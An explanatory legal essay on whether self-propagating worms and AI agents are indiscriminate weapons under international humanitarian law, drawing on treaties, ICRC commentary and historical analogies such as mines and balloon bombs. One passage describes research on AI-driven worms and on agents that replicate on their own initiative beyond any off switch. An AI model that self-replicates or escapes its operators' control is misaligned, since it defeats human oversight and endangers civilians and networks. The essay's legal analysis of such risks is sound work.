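# Self-propagating cyber and AI agents and the ban on indiscriminate weapons

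## What is a self-propagating agent, and which law of war applies to it?

A self-propagating agent is software that copies itself to other computers and decides its next steps without an operator's command. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and bans inherently indiscriminate weapons. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if, by its nature, it cannot be aimed at a specific military target or its effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. No treaty settles whether this ban covers self-propagating agents.

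Suppose a state at war releases software into the network that runs its enemy's air defences. The software copies itself, chooses its route based on the machines it finds, and disables those it classifies as military. The network is linked to a telephone company that carries both army and civilian traffic. Some copies spread through the company to a hospital and then to several firms in a third country. By then the operators have lost contact with the software and cannot recall any of the copies. The state may have used a weapon that IHL bans outright, or it may have used a lawful weapon unlawfully. It may also have broken no rule if the copies outside the air-defence network did nothing.

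The case is invented, but governments are working on similar software. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* advises "Australia and other states developing and deploying autonomous cyber capabilities" to reduce the risk of unintended effects and, where the law is uncertain, to limit indiscriminate ones. These capabilities are programs that carry out tasks on a network without real-time human control. Not all of them copy themselves, but those that do raise the harder legal problem.

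### Three ways to lose control

"Loss of control" can mean any of three failures, and they call for different legal answers.

The software may spread further than its operator intended, as when it jumps from the air-defence network to the telephone company in the case above. Its spread can become uncontrolled even when every copy runs exactly as written, much as wind can carry a normally burning fire from an enemy depot into a village.

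A self-propagating agent may act against targets nobody chose. For example, an agent meant to disable command servers might disable a hospital's patient records because it misclassified the machine that held them. This can happen even if the agent spreads only where intended, since a military network may contain a clinic or a payroll office.

The software may also change its behaviour after release. A copy that meets an unfamiliar defence may try a method that nobody tested, or pursue its goal in a way that its operator would have refused to approve. Even if the operator knew precisely what the program did on the day of release, that knowledge is then out of date.

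Each failure can occur alone. A worm can spread across the internet without its code changing, and an adaptive agent can keep changing its methods without leaving a sealed network. Spread bears mainly on whether the attacker can limit the weapon's effects. Wrong targets bear on whether the attacker can aim it, and changed behaviour bears on whether pre-release tests still describe how it behaves in the field. A safeguard against one failure may not prevent another. For example, a list of permitted network addresses limits spread but doesn't stop an agent from misjudging a machine on the list.

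### Worms, automated tools and AI agents

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help. The US government's definition, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Worm*, adds that the program is self-contained and uses networks to spread. A virus, according to the engineering association IEEE, has to attach itself to an existing program or file to travel. Worms spread quickly because they don't need such a carrier. In good conditions, according to IEEE, a single copy can infect thousands of machines within minutes.

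The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the damage, not the part that spreads it. TechTarget's *Computer worm* gives two typical examples: a payload that deletes files and one that lets an attacker control the machine remotely. A worm may infect a hundred thousand computers while its payload acts on only one. A worm without a payload can still do harm, because copying itself uses up processing power and network capacity. The law on attacks is concerned with damage, and the number of infected machines is weak evidence of how much damage a worm did.

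Programs also differ in how they determine their next step. Every copy of a worm with fixed code follows the same routine, which its author set in advance. WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017 and locked users' files for ransom, was such a worm. On each new machine, it searched the network for more computers it could infect, whoever owned them.

An automated tool follows preset conditions, doing A if it finds one thing and B otherwise. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It was also a worm, which copied itself widely but activated its payload only where it found a particular piece of Siemens control software. The developer of such a tool can list in advance everything it might do, even without being able to foresee every machine it will meet.

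That last point does not hold for an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Its author supplies the goal and some tools, and the model works out the steps from what it encounters. Most AI agents never copy themselves. A self-propagating agent is one that also spreads like a worm, and such software already exists in laboratories. In the experiments behind *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), an AI-driven worm spread from one machine through an isolated test network. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes worms that people release on purpose from agents that begin to replicate on their own initiative, for which there would be "no single off switch".

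Fixed code is therefore enough to lose control of spread, and enough to hit targets nobody chose, since a worm like WannaCry does not discriminate between owners at all. Preset conditions narrow the targets, but a condition can still match a machine that its author never thought of. Changed behaviour is in practice the AI agent's problem. (An operator can also send a worm new instructions after release, but then the operator has chosen the change.)

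### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) has no separate rules for software, so lawyers apply its general rules on attacks. The main written source for these is Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty that codifies the rules on attacks and weapons in wars between states. The treaty defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Lawyers dispute whether disabling a computer qualifies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes *International Humanitarian Law*, a handbook on these rules by the lawyer Nils Melzer. The ICRC's readings of IHL carry weight but do not bind states.

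Under the foundational rule of *distinction*, the parties to a conflict must at all times tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and must direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. For example, soldiers may fire on an enemy platoon but not on the farmers in the next field.

An object is a *military objective* if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house from which a sniper is shooting can meet both conditions. It becomes a civilian object again once the sniper has gone and it no longer serves the enemy's military action. If in doubt about a home, a school or a place of worship, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

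Dual-use objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes, are the hardest to classify, and computer networks contain many of them. Under the ICRC handbook's interpretation, a power plant or communications network that meets the two conditions is a military objective even if civilians depend on it, and the harm to those civilians is then weighed under the proportionality rule. On this view, the telephone company in the hypothetical case might well be a lawful target. The hospital would not be, nor would the firms abroad, unless they too were contributing to the enemy's military action.

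*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Bombing a large munitions factory can be lawful even if the attacker foresees that the blast will kill a few people living beside it. Dropping the same bomb on a single parked lorry, with the same deaths, probably would not be. IHL sets no figure at which harm becomes excessive, but the handbook requires planners to count foreseeable knock-on effects, such as the strain on medical services long after an attack on an electricity grid.

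The rule depends on what planners could expect, so a worm that spreads further than anyone expected does not break it for that reason alone. But an attacker who releases a program knowing that nobody can predict its reach can't easily claim to be surprised when it spreads widely. Wide spread is then an expected result, and planners should include it in their calculation before the release.

*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take even when the expected harm is not excessive. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In Melzer's example, attackers must stop if they discover mid-attack that a poorly marked military truck is serving only as an ambulance.

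Probably no one could stop an attack by software that is beyond recall, but the duty to choose suitable means applies before the attack begins and may be the stricter constraint. An attacker who could have built in an expiry date or an off switch, and did not, failed in that duty before the software began to spread. The treaty also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations generally, not only in attacks. An operation could therefore breach the duty of care even if disabling the computers did not legally count as an attack.

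### Treaty and customary law

Additional Protocol I binds the states that have joined it. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it.

Most of the rules above also bind those three states as customary law, which is unwritten law that binds states because they follow it in practice and accept it as law. Melzer gives the example of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which custom forbids a state to use even if it has joined neither Additional Protocol I nor the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal likewise treated the Hague Regulations of 1907 as binding on every state, whether or not it had ratified them.

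The usual reference for customary law is the ICRC's 2005 study. The list of rules in Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* includes distinction, the definition of a military objective, proportionality and nearly all the precautions, and marks them as applying both in wars between states and in internal conflicts. Their application to internal conflicts matters because treaties contain far less on those conflicts. The weakness of customary law is that it has no negotiated text. The study presents the ICRC's findings, as of 2005, about what states do and believe, and a government may contest any rule in it.

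Small differences in wording can matter for software. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. Henckaerts gives the customary version as a duty to "do everything feasible" to cancel or suspend it. A commander who cannot recall a worm has a better defence under the customary wording, at least for failing to recall it.

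### When these rules apply, and to whom

All of this applies only in armed conflict. According to the handbook, a conflict between states exists as soon as one uses armed force against another, however limited the fighting and whether or not anyone declares war. The threshold is higher within a state, where it requires protracted armed violence between the government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Riots and isolated attacks do not meet it. If the state in the invented case had released its software in peacetime, and the release did not itself begin an armed conflict, other bodies of law would govern it instead of the rules on attacks. Some IHL duties do apply in peacetime, including training in the rules and prosecuting war crimes. The most important for new software is the legal review, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

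During a conflict, the rules bind aggressor and defender equally and cover anything a party does for reasons related to the conflict. The ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) stresses that states and armed groups must ensure respect for IHL by anyone acting on their instructions or under their direction or control, and that a state cannot escape responsibility by having its own people pose as independent hacktivists. According to the handbook, those who violate IHL can still be prosecuted even if a program, rather than a human operator in real time, made the final "decision".

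### Banned weapons and misused weapons

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons* explains that IHL prohibits some weapons in themselves and regulates how people use the rest. Much of the argument about self-propagating agents is over which kind of restriction applies. Biological weapons are prohibited however carefully an army plans to use them. Rifles are lawful, but a soldier who fires one at random into a crowded market commits an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that does not distinguish military targets from civilians. The handbook's larger-scale example is the carpet bombing of the Second World War, in which air forces treated whole areas, with military objectives and civilians mixed together, as one target.

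In Henckaerts's list of customary rules, one rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks and another prohibits the use of weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". The second rule covers only use. Bans on making or stockpiling a weapon generally come from treaties about that particular weapon, such as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A state that built a worm and stored it without using it would therefore not breach the customary ban, even if the worm were clearly an indiscriminate weapon.

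The two levels raise different legal questions about the state's attack on the air-defence network. If its software is indiscriminate by nature, the release was unlawful whatever precautions the operators took, and what happened at the hospital matters only as evidence of the weapon's nature. If the software is a lawful weapon, the legality of this release depends on what the operators knew about the link to the telephone company, what harm they expected, and whether they could have closed the link or built in a way to recall the software. The same program might then be lawful against a sealed military network but unlawful against one with an outside connection.

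## When is a weapon indiscriminate by nature rather than by use?

The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons is written in Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, and hardly any state disputes the wording. Lawyers disagree about how often a weapon must fail before it counts as inherently indiscriminate, and about which limits apply to its effects. These disagreements seldom matter for a rifle, but they can determine whether a worm is lawful.

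### The wording of the rule

Article 51(4), which Just Security's *The Prohibition on Indiscriminate Attacks* reproduces, prohibits three kinds of indiscriminate attack. Paragraph (a) covers attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective. Paragraph (b) covers attacks that use a means (a weapon or other fighting equipment) or method (a way of fighting) "which cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Paragraph (c) covers attacks that use a means or method "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". Under all three paragraphs, an attack is indiscriminate only if this failing means that, by its nature, it would strike civilians or their property as readily as military objectives.

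Paragraph (a) is about conduct, such as a soldier firing a lawful rifle at random into a market. Paragraphs (b) and (c) are about what a weapon or a way of fighting can do, no matter who uses it. *Weapons Law as It Applies to Nuclear Weapons* (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2021) describes their focus as "the lawfulness of the weapon as such".

The conference that drafted the treaty adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, France voted against it because it thought the fourth paragraph was so complex that it would hamper a country defending itself from invasion. France later ratified the treaty without a reservation to the article. The ICRC found no official practice to the contrary and no competing definition from any state.

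The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law covers the same content in several rules. Rule 11 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Rule 12 repeats the three-part definition but replaces "this Protocol" with "international humanitarian law". Rule 71, as quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, prohibits the use of weapons "which are by nature indiscriminate". These rules apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

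The ICRC has not been consistent about how Rule 71 relates to Rule 12's definition of indiscriminate attacks. Its commentary on Rule 12 derives Rule 71 from paragraph (b) alone, which would make Rule 71 only about whether a weapon can be aimed at a military objective. But the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) cites Rule 71 for a ban on weapons that either cannot be aimed this way or have effects that cannot be limited as the law requires. If only aim counts, a worm that its operator can insert precisely into an enemy server satisfies Rule 71 however far it then spreads. Releasing it could still be an indiscriminate attack under paragraph (c) of Rule 12.

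Paragraph (c) also has less support in treaty law. The CCW's rules on mines repeat paragraphs (a) and (b) but not (c), and Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on civil wars, does not define indiscriminate attacks. A government that releases a worm against rebels on its own territory would therefore be bound by the effects test mainly through customary law.

The ICRC (2020) describes the bans on indiscriminate attacks, where they apply, as "absolute and not subject to feasibility". The duty to take precautions, by contrast, requires only what is feasible. An attacker accused of taking poor precautions could therefore argue in its defence that no better-controlled worm was available, but this would not excuse an indiscriminate attack.

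### Aim and effects

Self-propagating software can pass the aim test and fail the effects test, or the other way round.

Suppose an operator plants a worm on a chosen server in an enemy air-defence headquarters. The worm erases the server, as intended, then copies itself through a maintenance link to a hospital and a bank and erases their machines too. The operator could aim the worm at its first target but could not limit its effects after that.

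Suppose a program travels to ten random machines on a national network, shuts each down for an hour and deletes itself. Its effects are small and brief, and its author knows their extent in advance. But it fails the test of aim because nobody can direct it at a military objective.

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg say that a reviewer of a nuclear weapon must consider separately whether the weapon can engage a specific military objective and whether its user can feasibly limit the effects to that objective. The effects they list include the blast, the amount and likely spread of fallout, the harm to health, and how long these effects last. Most of these have an equivalent in software. For a worm, the reviewer would want to know what the payload does to a machine, how many machines the copies can reach, and whether the copying ever stops by itself.

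A weapon does not fail the effects test just because it spreads. It must also be of a nature to *strike* civilians and military objectives without distinction. If a worm copies itself to a million civilian computers and lies dormant on all of them, its operator no longer controls it, but the worm has struck those computers only if an unwanted copy counts as damage.

The ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the Additional Protocols, edited by Yves Sandoz, Christophe Swinarski and Bruno Zimmermann, distinguishes bacteriological weapons, whose effects nobody can limit in any circumstances, from fire and water, whose effects depend on the circumstances. Fire or water may stay confined, or may escape their users' control completely and cause heavy civilian losses. A worm with fixed code seems more like fire, because how far it spreads depends on the network as well as the program, and an attacker who knows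 the network may be able to predict where it will stop.

### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The International Court of Justice (1996) affirmed that the law forbids weapons and ways of fighting "precluding any distinction between civilian and military targets". It reasoned that states must never make civilians the object of attack, and so must never use weapons incapable of making that distinction. According to the ICRC, the court called this an "intransgressible" principle of customary law, meaning that no state may set it aside.

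The phrase "incapable of distinguishing" makes sense only if it means that nobody can use the weapon in a way that distinguishes military from civilian targets. Read literally, it would describe every bomb, because the person aiming does the distinguishing. Software is unusual because it can also distinguish between targets itself. A program can inspect a machine before it acts, and an AI agent may be able to tell a radar controller from a hospital database. That ability counts in the agent's favour if it is reliable.

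The court applied the principle hesitantly. According to the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *The Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice and the Statute*, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom argued that the legality of a nuclear strike would depend on the circumstances. The court replied that no state defending limited use, such as a strike with a small tactical warhead, had specified the circumstances that would justify it. It concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote carried the conclusion.

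Judge Gilbert Guillaume wrote separately that customary law contains a single absolute prohibition in this field, on "blind" weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, and that nuclear weapons do not necessarily belong to that class. If a nuclear warhead can fall outside the prohibition because some use of it might be lawful, a state could surely argue the same for a worm. The court's opinion is advisory, though, and its caution partly reflected a lack of facts about how states might use nuclear weapons.

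### Every possible use, or normal use?

The narrowest reading of "by nature" makes a weapon unlawful in itself only if every possible use of it would break the law. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual comes close to this reading. Its general test is whether a weapon cannot be used in accordance with distinction and proportionality. Excessive harm must be a necessary result of using the weapon, not just a serious risk. Just Security summarises the same category as weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes the manual as authoritative guidance for its personnel, though the manual states that its views are not necessarily those of the US government as a whole.

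The ICRC sets a higher bar. On its reading, weapons must be capable of lawful use "in all of the normal or expected circumstances of their use". Freak circumstances don't count for or against a weapon, whether they involve a lawful strike or misuse. But a weapon that can be used lawfully in nine expected settings and not in a tenth fails, unless its owner rules out using it in the tenth. In March 2026, the ICRC (2026) restated the aim test as whether a user can "reliably" direct the weapon at military objectives, so hitting them occasionally would not be enough.

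Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg use a similar measure for the separate rule against unnecessary suffering, looking at the inevitable consequences of a weapon in its "intended or designed circumstances of use". Applied to indiscriminate weapons, this measure would focus on what the designers built the weapon to do and give less weight to uses that everybody expects but nobody designed it for.

The case for the narrow reading is that other rules already prohibit indiscriminate uses. Banning the weapon itself would additionally stop only uses that harm no civilian, which is hard to justify as a protection for civilians. But almost any weapon has some possible use that would spare civilians. A crew could release anthrax against a lone warship in mid-ocean, or fire a very inaccurate rocket at an army camp in an empty desert. If such uses are enough to exempt a weapon, the rule bans almost nothing.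 The ICRC's reading avoids that result but leaves open who decides what use is normal. A state that writes its own instructions for a weapon can specify a narrow use and then use the weapon differently in wartime.

Arguments about older weapons show how easily a weapon's nature can be confused with its use. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israeli and Saudi cities in 1991. According to Crimes of War, the Pentagon told Congress that the missiles, which were not much more accurate than the German V-2 of the Second World War, were indiscriminate. But the passage that Just Security quotes from the Pentagon's report condemns their use against cities, and Just Security considers that Iraq could have directed them at military objectives. Aircrews can also direct cluster bombs effectively at tank formations and airfields, according to Crimes of War, although critics often call these bombs indiscriminate.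 An inaccurate or wide-area weapon is easier to aim at a large target. For a worm, the comparable target would be a network on which every machine is a military objective.

The ICRC thinks some weapons are indiscriminate by nature because of how their software works. It argues in the 2025 paper that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing, and that the concern is greater if machine learning can change how the weapon functions after an attack begins. By 2026 it was a little more cautious, writing that the lack of control over such weapons "potentially renders them indiscriminate by nature". The ICRC was writing about weapons that choose targets through sensors and not about malware, but its reasoning would extend to an adaptive agent.

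Guns are lawful even though no gunner can predict where a given artillery shell will land, because gunners know the odds. The ICRC considers a similar case for swarms of machines, whose behaviour a commander could foresee only as a set of probabilities based on the conditions the designers anticipated. It doubts that this is enough to let the commander direct the weapon or limit its effects. Whether it is enough depends on whether odds measured in testing still hold in the field. They largely do for guns, but may not for software that meets machines nobody tested it on. This seems a better ground for concern than the mere fact that nobody can explain each output.

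### Limited by what?

"Limited as required" is an incomplete standard because it does not state the requirements it refers to. The ICRC concedes in its commentary on Rule 12 that the reasoning behind the phrase "begs the question as to what those limitations are". The two main candidates are proportionality and control.

The proportionality reading starts from the words "by this Protocol". The treaty's most familiar limit on civilian harm is the proportionality rule, and Article 51(5)(b) lists a breach of it as one example of an indiscriminate attack. Later treaty practice gives this reading some support. When states amended the CCW's protocol on mines in 1996, they kept a three-part definition of indiscriminate use, with proportionality as the third part. The US manual's test also includes proportionality. On this reading, uncontrolled spread is acceptable as long as the expected civilian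 harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, so a worm that slows a hundred thousand civilian computers for a minute each might pass.

On the control reading, the user must be able to confine a weapon's effects in time and space. The ICRC concludes that state practice suggests a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its effects are uncontrollable in both respects and likely to strike civilians and military objectives without distinction. The US Navy's handbook for commanders, quoted by Just Security, gives chemical and biological weapons as examples of weapons whose effects users cannot limit. NYCLA, the New York County lawyers' association, reports that the United States has recognised that using weapons with uncontrollable effects is unlawful. The worm that slows computers for a minute would probably fail this test, because nobody can say how many machines it will reach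 or when it will stop.

The US Air Force pamphlet *International Law* (1976) combines the two. It treats effects as uncontrollable when they escape the user's control in time or space in a way that necessarily creates an excessive risk to civilians. It also counts injury to civilians in other countries, where a worm may well spread. The ICRC's Rule 12 commentary describes biological weapons in nearly the same way, saying that their effects escape the launcher's control, may strike combatants and civilians alike, and "necessarily create a risk of excessive civilian casualties".

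This combined reading fits the texts best. It lets paragraph (c) add something to the ordinary proportionality rule, because the paragraph concerns a weapon's built-in tendency rather than one planner's estimate. It also keeps the condition that the weapon must strike civilians. The pamphlet is weak authority by itself because it states that it is not official US policy. But it appeared a year before states adopted the treaty, which suggests that the effects test was not invented in 1977.

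Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg explain that some NATO members made statements excluding nuclear weapons from the treaty's new rules, and that those states may still regard paragraphs (b) and (c) as new. For all other weapons, including software, the two lawyers consider the ban on indiscriminate weapons to be customary law that binds every state, and the NATO statements provide no exemption.

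### Does a treaty have to name the weapon?

Some governments accept the general rule but deny that it makes a weapon unlawful unless a treaty or a specific customary rule also prohibits that weapon. The ICRC's commentary on Rule 71 records this disagreement. The ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* discusses the same disagreement over Rule 70, the rule on unnecessary suffering. No treaty names worms or self-propagating agents. If a specific prohibition is necessary, no such program is an unlawful weapon today, and only the rules on attacks restrict it.

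Courts have assessed weapons under general principles and customary law without requiring a treaty that names them. The International Court of Justice found no comprehensive treaty ban on using nuclear weapons but still measured them against the general principles. In 1996 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined the use of cluster bombs under customary law when it reviewed the indictment of the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić. States did not conclude a treaty against cluster munitions until 2008. The United States and Jordan told a UN committee in 1992 that it is a war crime to use a means of combat whose effects the user cannot limit as the law of armed conflict requires. They did not require that a treaty name the weapon.

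In practice, governments have usually used treaties to ban particular weapons, as they did with blinding lasers. The ICRC recommends a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, even though it thinks existing law already prohibits many of them. The general rule against indiscriminate weapons can probably outlaw a weapon on its own, but without a treaty or a court ruling, the state that builds the weapon decides first, and often alone, whether the rule applies.

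### One worm on two networks

A hypothetical worm with fixed code infects any computer running a common operating system, copies itself to other computers, and erases the disk an hour later. It has no expiry date or off switch, and it does not check whose machine it is on. This example assumes that erasing disks legally counts as an attack.

A state at war first releases the worm on an air-defence network that has no outside connection and contains only the enemy's military computers. The worm wipes every disk by evening. The operators directed the attack at a military objective, and they expected no civilian harm, so proportionality is satisfied. Control is harder to establish, because the worm had no built-in limits and stopped only at the edge of the network. But the attackers knew where the network ended and relied on it, and the worm could not strike a civilian. The release is lawful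 under every reading of "limited as required", unless control has to be a feature of the program itself, which none of the sources requires.

The same state then releases the same file on the open internet, hoping a copy will reach the enemy's defence ministry. Nobody can direct it only at the ministry. It erases machines in homes, clinics and neutral countries for as long as it finds new ones to infect. The expected civilian harm is enormous, and the military gain is uncertain. This release fails on aim, proportionality and control.

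With a milder payload, the readings of the effects test give different results. If the worm only slows each machine for a minute, releasing it on the open internet may satisfy the proportionality reading, and probably the combined reading too, but it still fails a pure control test. Aim is also still a problem, because the worm slows every machine it reaches. Adding a check so that the payload acts only on air-defence software would largely solve the aim problem, but the worm would spread just as far.

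Whether the disk-erasing worm is an unlawful *weapon* still depends on how one reads "by nature" and, under one of the four readings below, on what the state built the worm to do.

| When is a weapon unlawful in itself? | Worm built for closed military networks | Worm built for the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Only if no possible use is lawful | Lawful weapon | Lawful weapon, because a closed-network use remains possible |
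| If it fails in its normal or expected use | Lawful weapon, unless escape is to be expected | Unlawful weapon |
| If its user cannot aim it or limit its effects anywhere | Lawful weapon | Lawful weapon, though this release is an indiscriminate attack |
| Only if a treaty or specific customary rule names it | Lawful weapon | Lawful weapon |

The verdict on the weapon changes only under the "normal or expected use" standard, where the same code can be judged indiscriminate by nature in one case and not in another. That is odd for a rule about a weapon's nature, but less so if the weapon includes its targeting data, its instructions and the network it was made for, as a missile system includes its guidance. A reviewer would then need to examine these as well as the code.

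### Why one lawful use can defeat the ban

On the narrow reading, a weapon is unlawful by nature only if it has no lawful use. Nearly any worm, however destructive, could be lawfully released on a closed network. A state accused of possessing a banned weapon therefore need only describe an isolated military network and say that its operators would use the worm there.

If a weapon is not indiscriminate by nature, critics have to show that a particular release was an indiscriminate attack, which is harder to prove from outside. Townley, in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, observes that outside critics often lack internal targeting data, so they tend to judge an attack by its effects or assert that the weapon itself is unlawful. Malware makes the problem worse, because analysts can often recover the code within days but cannot learn from it what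 the planners believed about the network's connections.

The defence is weaker under the ICRC's standard because it depends on the network really being closed. A technician may carry an infected laptop out of the building, or a supplier may have installed a modem that appears on no diagram. If such gaps are common enough, escape is one of the expected circumstances of use, and a worm that becomes indiscriminate on escape fails the standard even if its owner intends to release it only on isolated networks. An expiry date or a check on the target would help, since either still works after the worm escapes.

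A self-propagating agent makes the closed-network defence weaker still. With fixed code, the attacker has to know the network and the few ways the worm can spread. An agent that works out its own next steps may find a connection that the attacker's engineers overlooked. Whether the network is closed then depends partly on how capable the agent is, which its operator may not know when releasing it.

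## Which earlier weapons were restricted because their users lost control of them?

The oldest treaty on weapons that escape their users' control deals with naval mines. In their war of 1904–05, Russia and Japan laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, off the coasts of China and Korea. Many broke loose and kept sinking Chinese fishing and trading boats after the war ended. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII of 1907.

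Article 1, as published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target. The drafters accepted that navies would lose control of some mines, and regulated what the mines did afterwards.

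A programmer could apply either mine rule to a worm. The worm could stop an hour after its last contact with its operator, like the drifting mine, or as soon as it detected that it was outside its intended network, like the mine that slips its mooring. Either feature has a military disadvantage, because a worm that lost contact halfway through a lawful attack would stop too early. Stopping a worm also achieves less than disarming a mine, because anyone who finds the stopped worm can study its code, remove the timer and release it again.

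The convention had little direct effect. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* reports that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. One reason is that it binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it. It also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise without contact. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has shaped customary law on sea mines. A treaty that defined worms by today's techniques might become outdated in the same way, while its central idea survived as customary law.

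### Flying bombs and balloons

Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London in June 1944 and V-2 ballistic missiles in September. The V-1 held a preset course until a propeller-driven counter reached the set distance, then dived. Either weapon could hit a large city but not a chosen building in it. Together they killed nearly 9,000 civilians in Britain.

Japan had little control over where its balloon bombs landed. Between November 1944 and April 1945 it released about 9,000 hydrogen balloons into the high-altitude winds over the Pacific, each with a device that dropped sandbags when the balloon sank too low. People found or sighted about 300 of them in North America. One killed a woman and five children on an outing in Oregon. Another, by chance, briefly cut the power to the Hanford site, where the United States was making plutonium for the atomic bomb.

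No treaty on either weapon followed, and the Nuremberg tribunal convicted nobody for using V-weapons. The Allies had bombed whole cities themselves, which probably made them reluctant to bring such a case. The clearest official condemnation is in the US Air Force's 1976 pamphlet on international law, which gives the V-1 and the balloons as examples of weapons regarded as unlawful during the war because nobody could aim them at military objectives *as deployed*. That qualification leaves room for other uses. Germany also fired both V-weapons at Antwerp, then a major Allied supply port and a much larger military target than any building in London.

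A worm released on the open internet resembles the balloons because its operator does not choose its route or where it arrives. But unlike a balloon, which could not distinguish a forest from an arms factory, a worm can check what it has reached before it activates its payload.

### Biological weapons

Of the earlier weapons, contagious germs are the most like computer worms. Both multiply using their victims' resources, so an attacker needs to release very little. Both spread through ordinary contact, cross borders and may come back to the attacker's side. Either can also escape its user's control, even if it is released on the intended target.

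The ICRC recounts that states banned the use of biological weapons in a 1925 protocol, and their development, stockpiling and transfer in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The 1925 protocol deals mainly with poison gas, which it says the civilised world has justly condemned, and extends the ban on gas to bacteriological warfare. The preamble of the 1972 convention calls the use of germs as weapons repugnant to the conscience of mankind, and presents the ban as a step towards eliminating weapons of mass destruction. Neither treaty gives indiscriminate effects as its reason for the ban.

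Concern about control was part of the politics around the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. When President Richard Nixon renounced US biological weapons in 1969, he cited their unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences. That year, a UN General Assembly resolution condemned chemical and biological warfare partly because its effects are often uncontrollable and may injure combatants and non-combatants alike. Its other reasons were the risk of escalation and the horror people had always felt at these methods.

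The scope of the ban confirms that contagion was only part of the reason for it. The 1972 convention also covers toxins, which do not reproduce, and anthrax, which rarely passes from one person to another. Customary law has a rule against biological weapons that is separate from its general rule on indiscriminate weapons. States outlawed biological weapons by name and for several reasons, although lawyers often cite them simply as an example of uncontrollable effects. Only one of those reasons, uncontrolled spread, applies to a worm that disables computers. The analogy therefore supports applying the effects test strictly to worms, but not extending the whole biological ban to them.

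Even in how hard they are to control, biological weapons and self-propagating software are only partly alike. A programmer can instruct a worm to infect only military computers and to stop spreading on a chosen date, which nobody can do with an ordinary biological virus. Software companies can also distribute a patch within days, though many owners install it late. The comparison is closer if the software changes as it spreads. An agent that works out new ways into machines may act in ways nobody anticipated, just as a germ may mutate into a form that no laboratory tested.

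### Landmines that switch themselves off

A landmine stays where a soldier put it, but the soldier loses control over when it explodes and who sets it off. A child may step on it ten years after the war.

In 1996, states tried to limit that danger by putting time limits on mines in the CCW's Amended Protocol II. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, lists self-destruction and self-deactivation as requirements in the protocol's technical annex. A self-destruction mechanism blows up the mine after a set time, while self-deactivation leaves it inoperable when an essential part, such as the battery, runs down. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery need both. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Soldiers may lay mines by hand without these features,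 but only in marked areas that they fence off and monitor.

The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) makes each party responsible for all the mines it uses, including those with timers, and commits it to "clear, remove, destroy or maintain" them. No treaty imposes a similar duty to clean up malware.

The permitted failure rates would not work for software that copies itself. If an army scatters 10,000 mines and one in a thousand outlasts its timer and battery, ten dangerous mines remain. If a worm reaches 10,000 computers and ten copies fail to shut down on their expiry date, those ten may go on spreading. If the timer is a fixed calendar date, each new copy inherits a date that has already passed, so the worm can survive only on machines whose clocks are wrong. If the timer restarts with each copy, the worm as a whole may never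 expire, even when every timer works.

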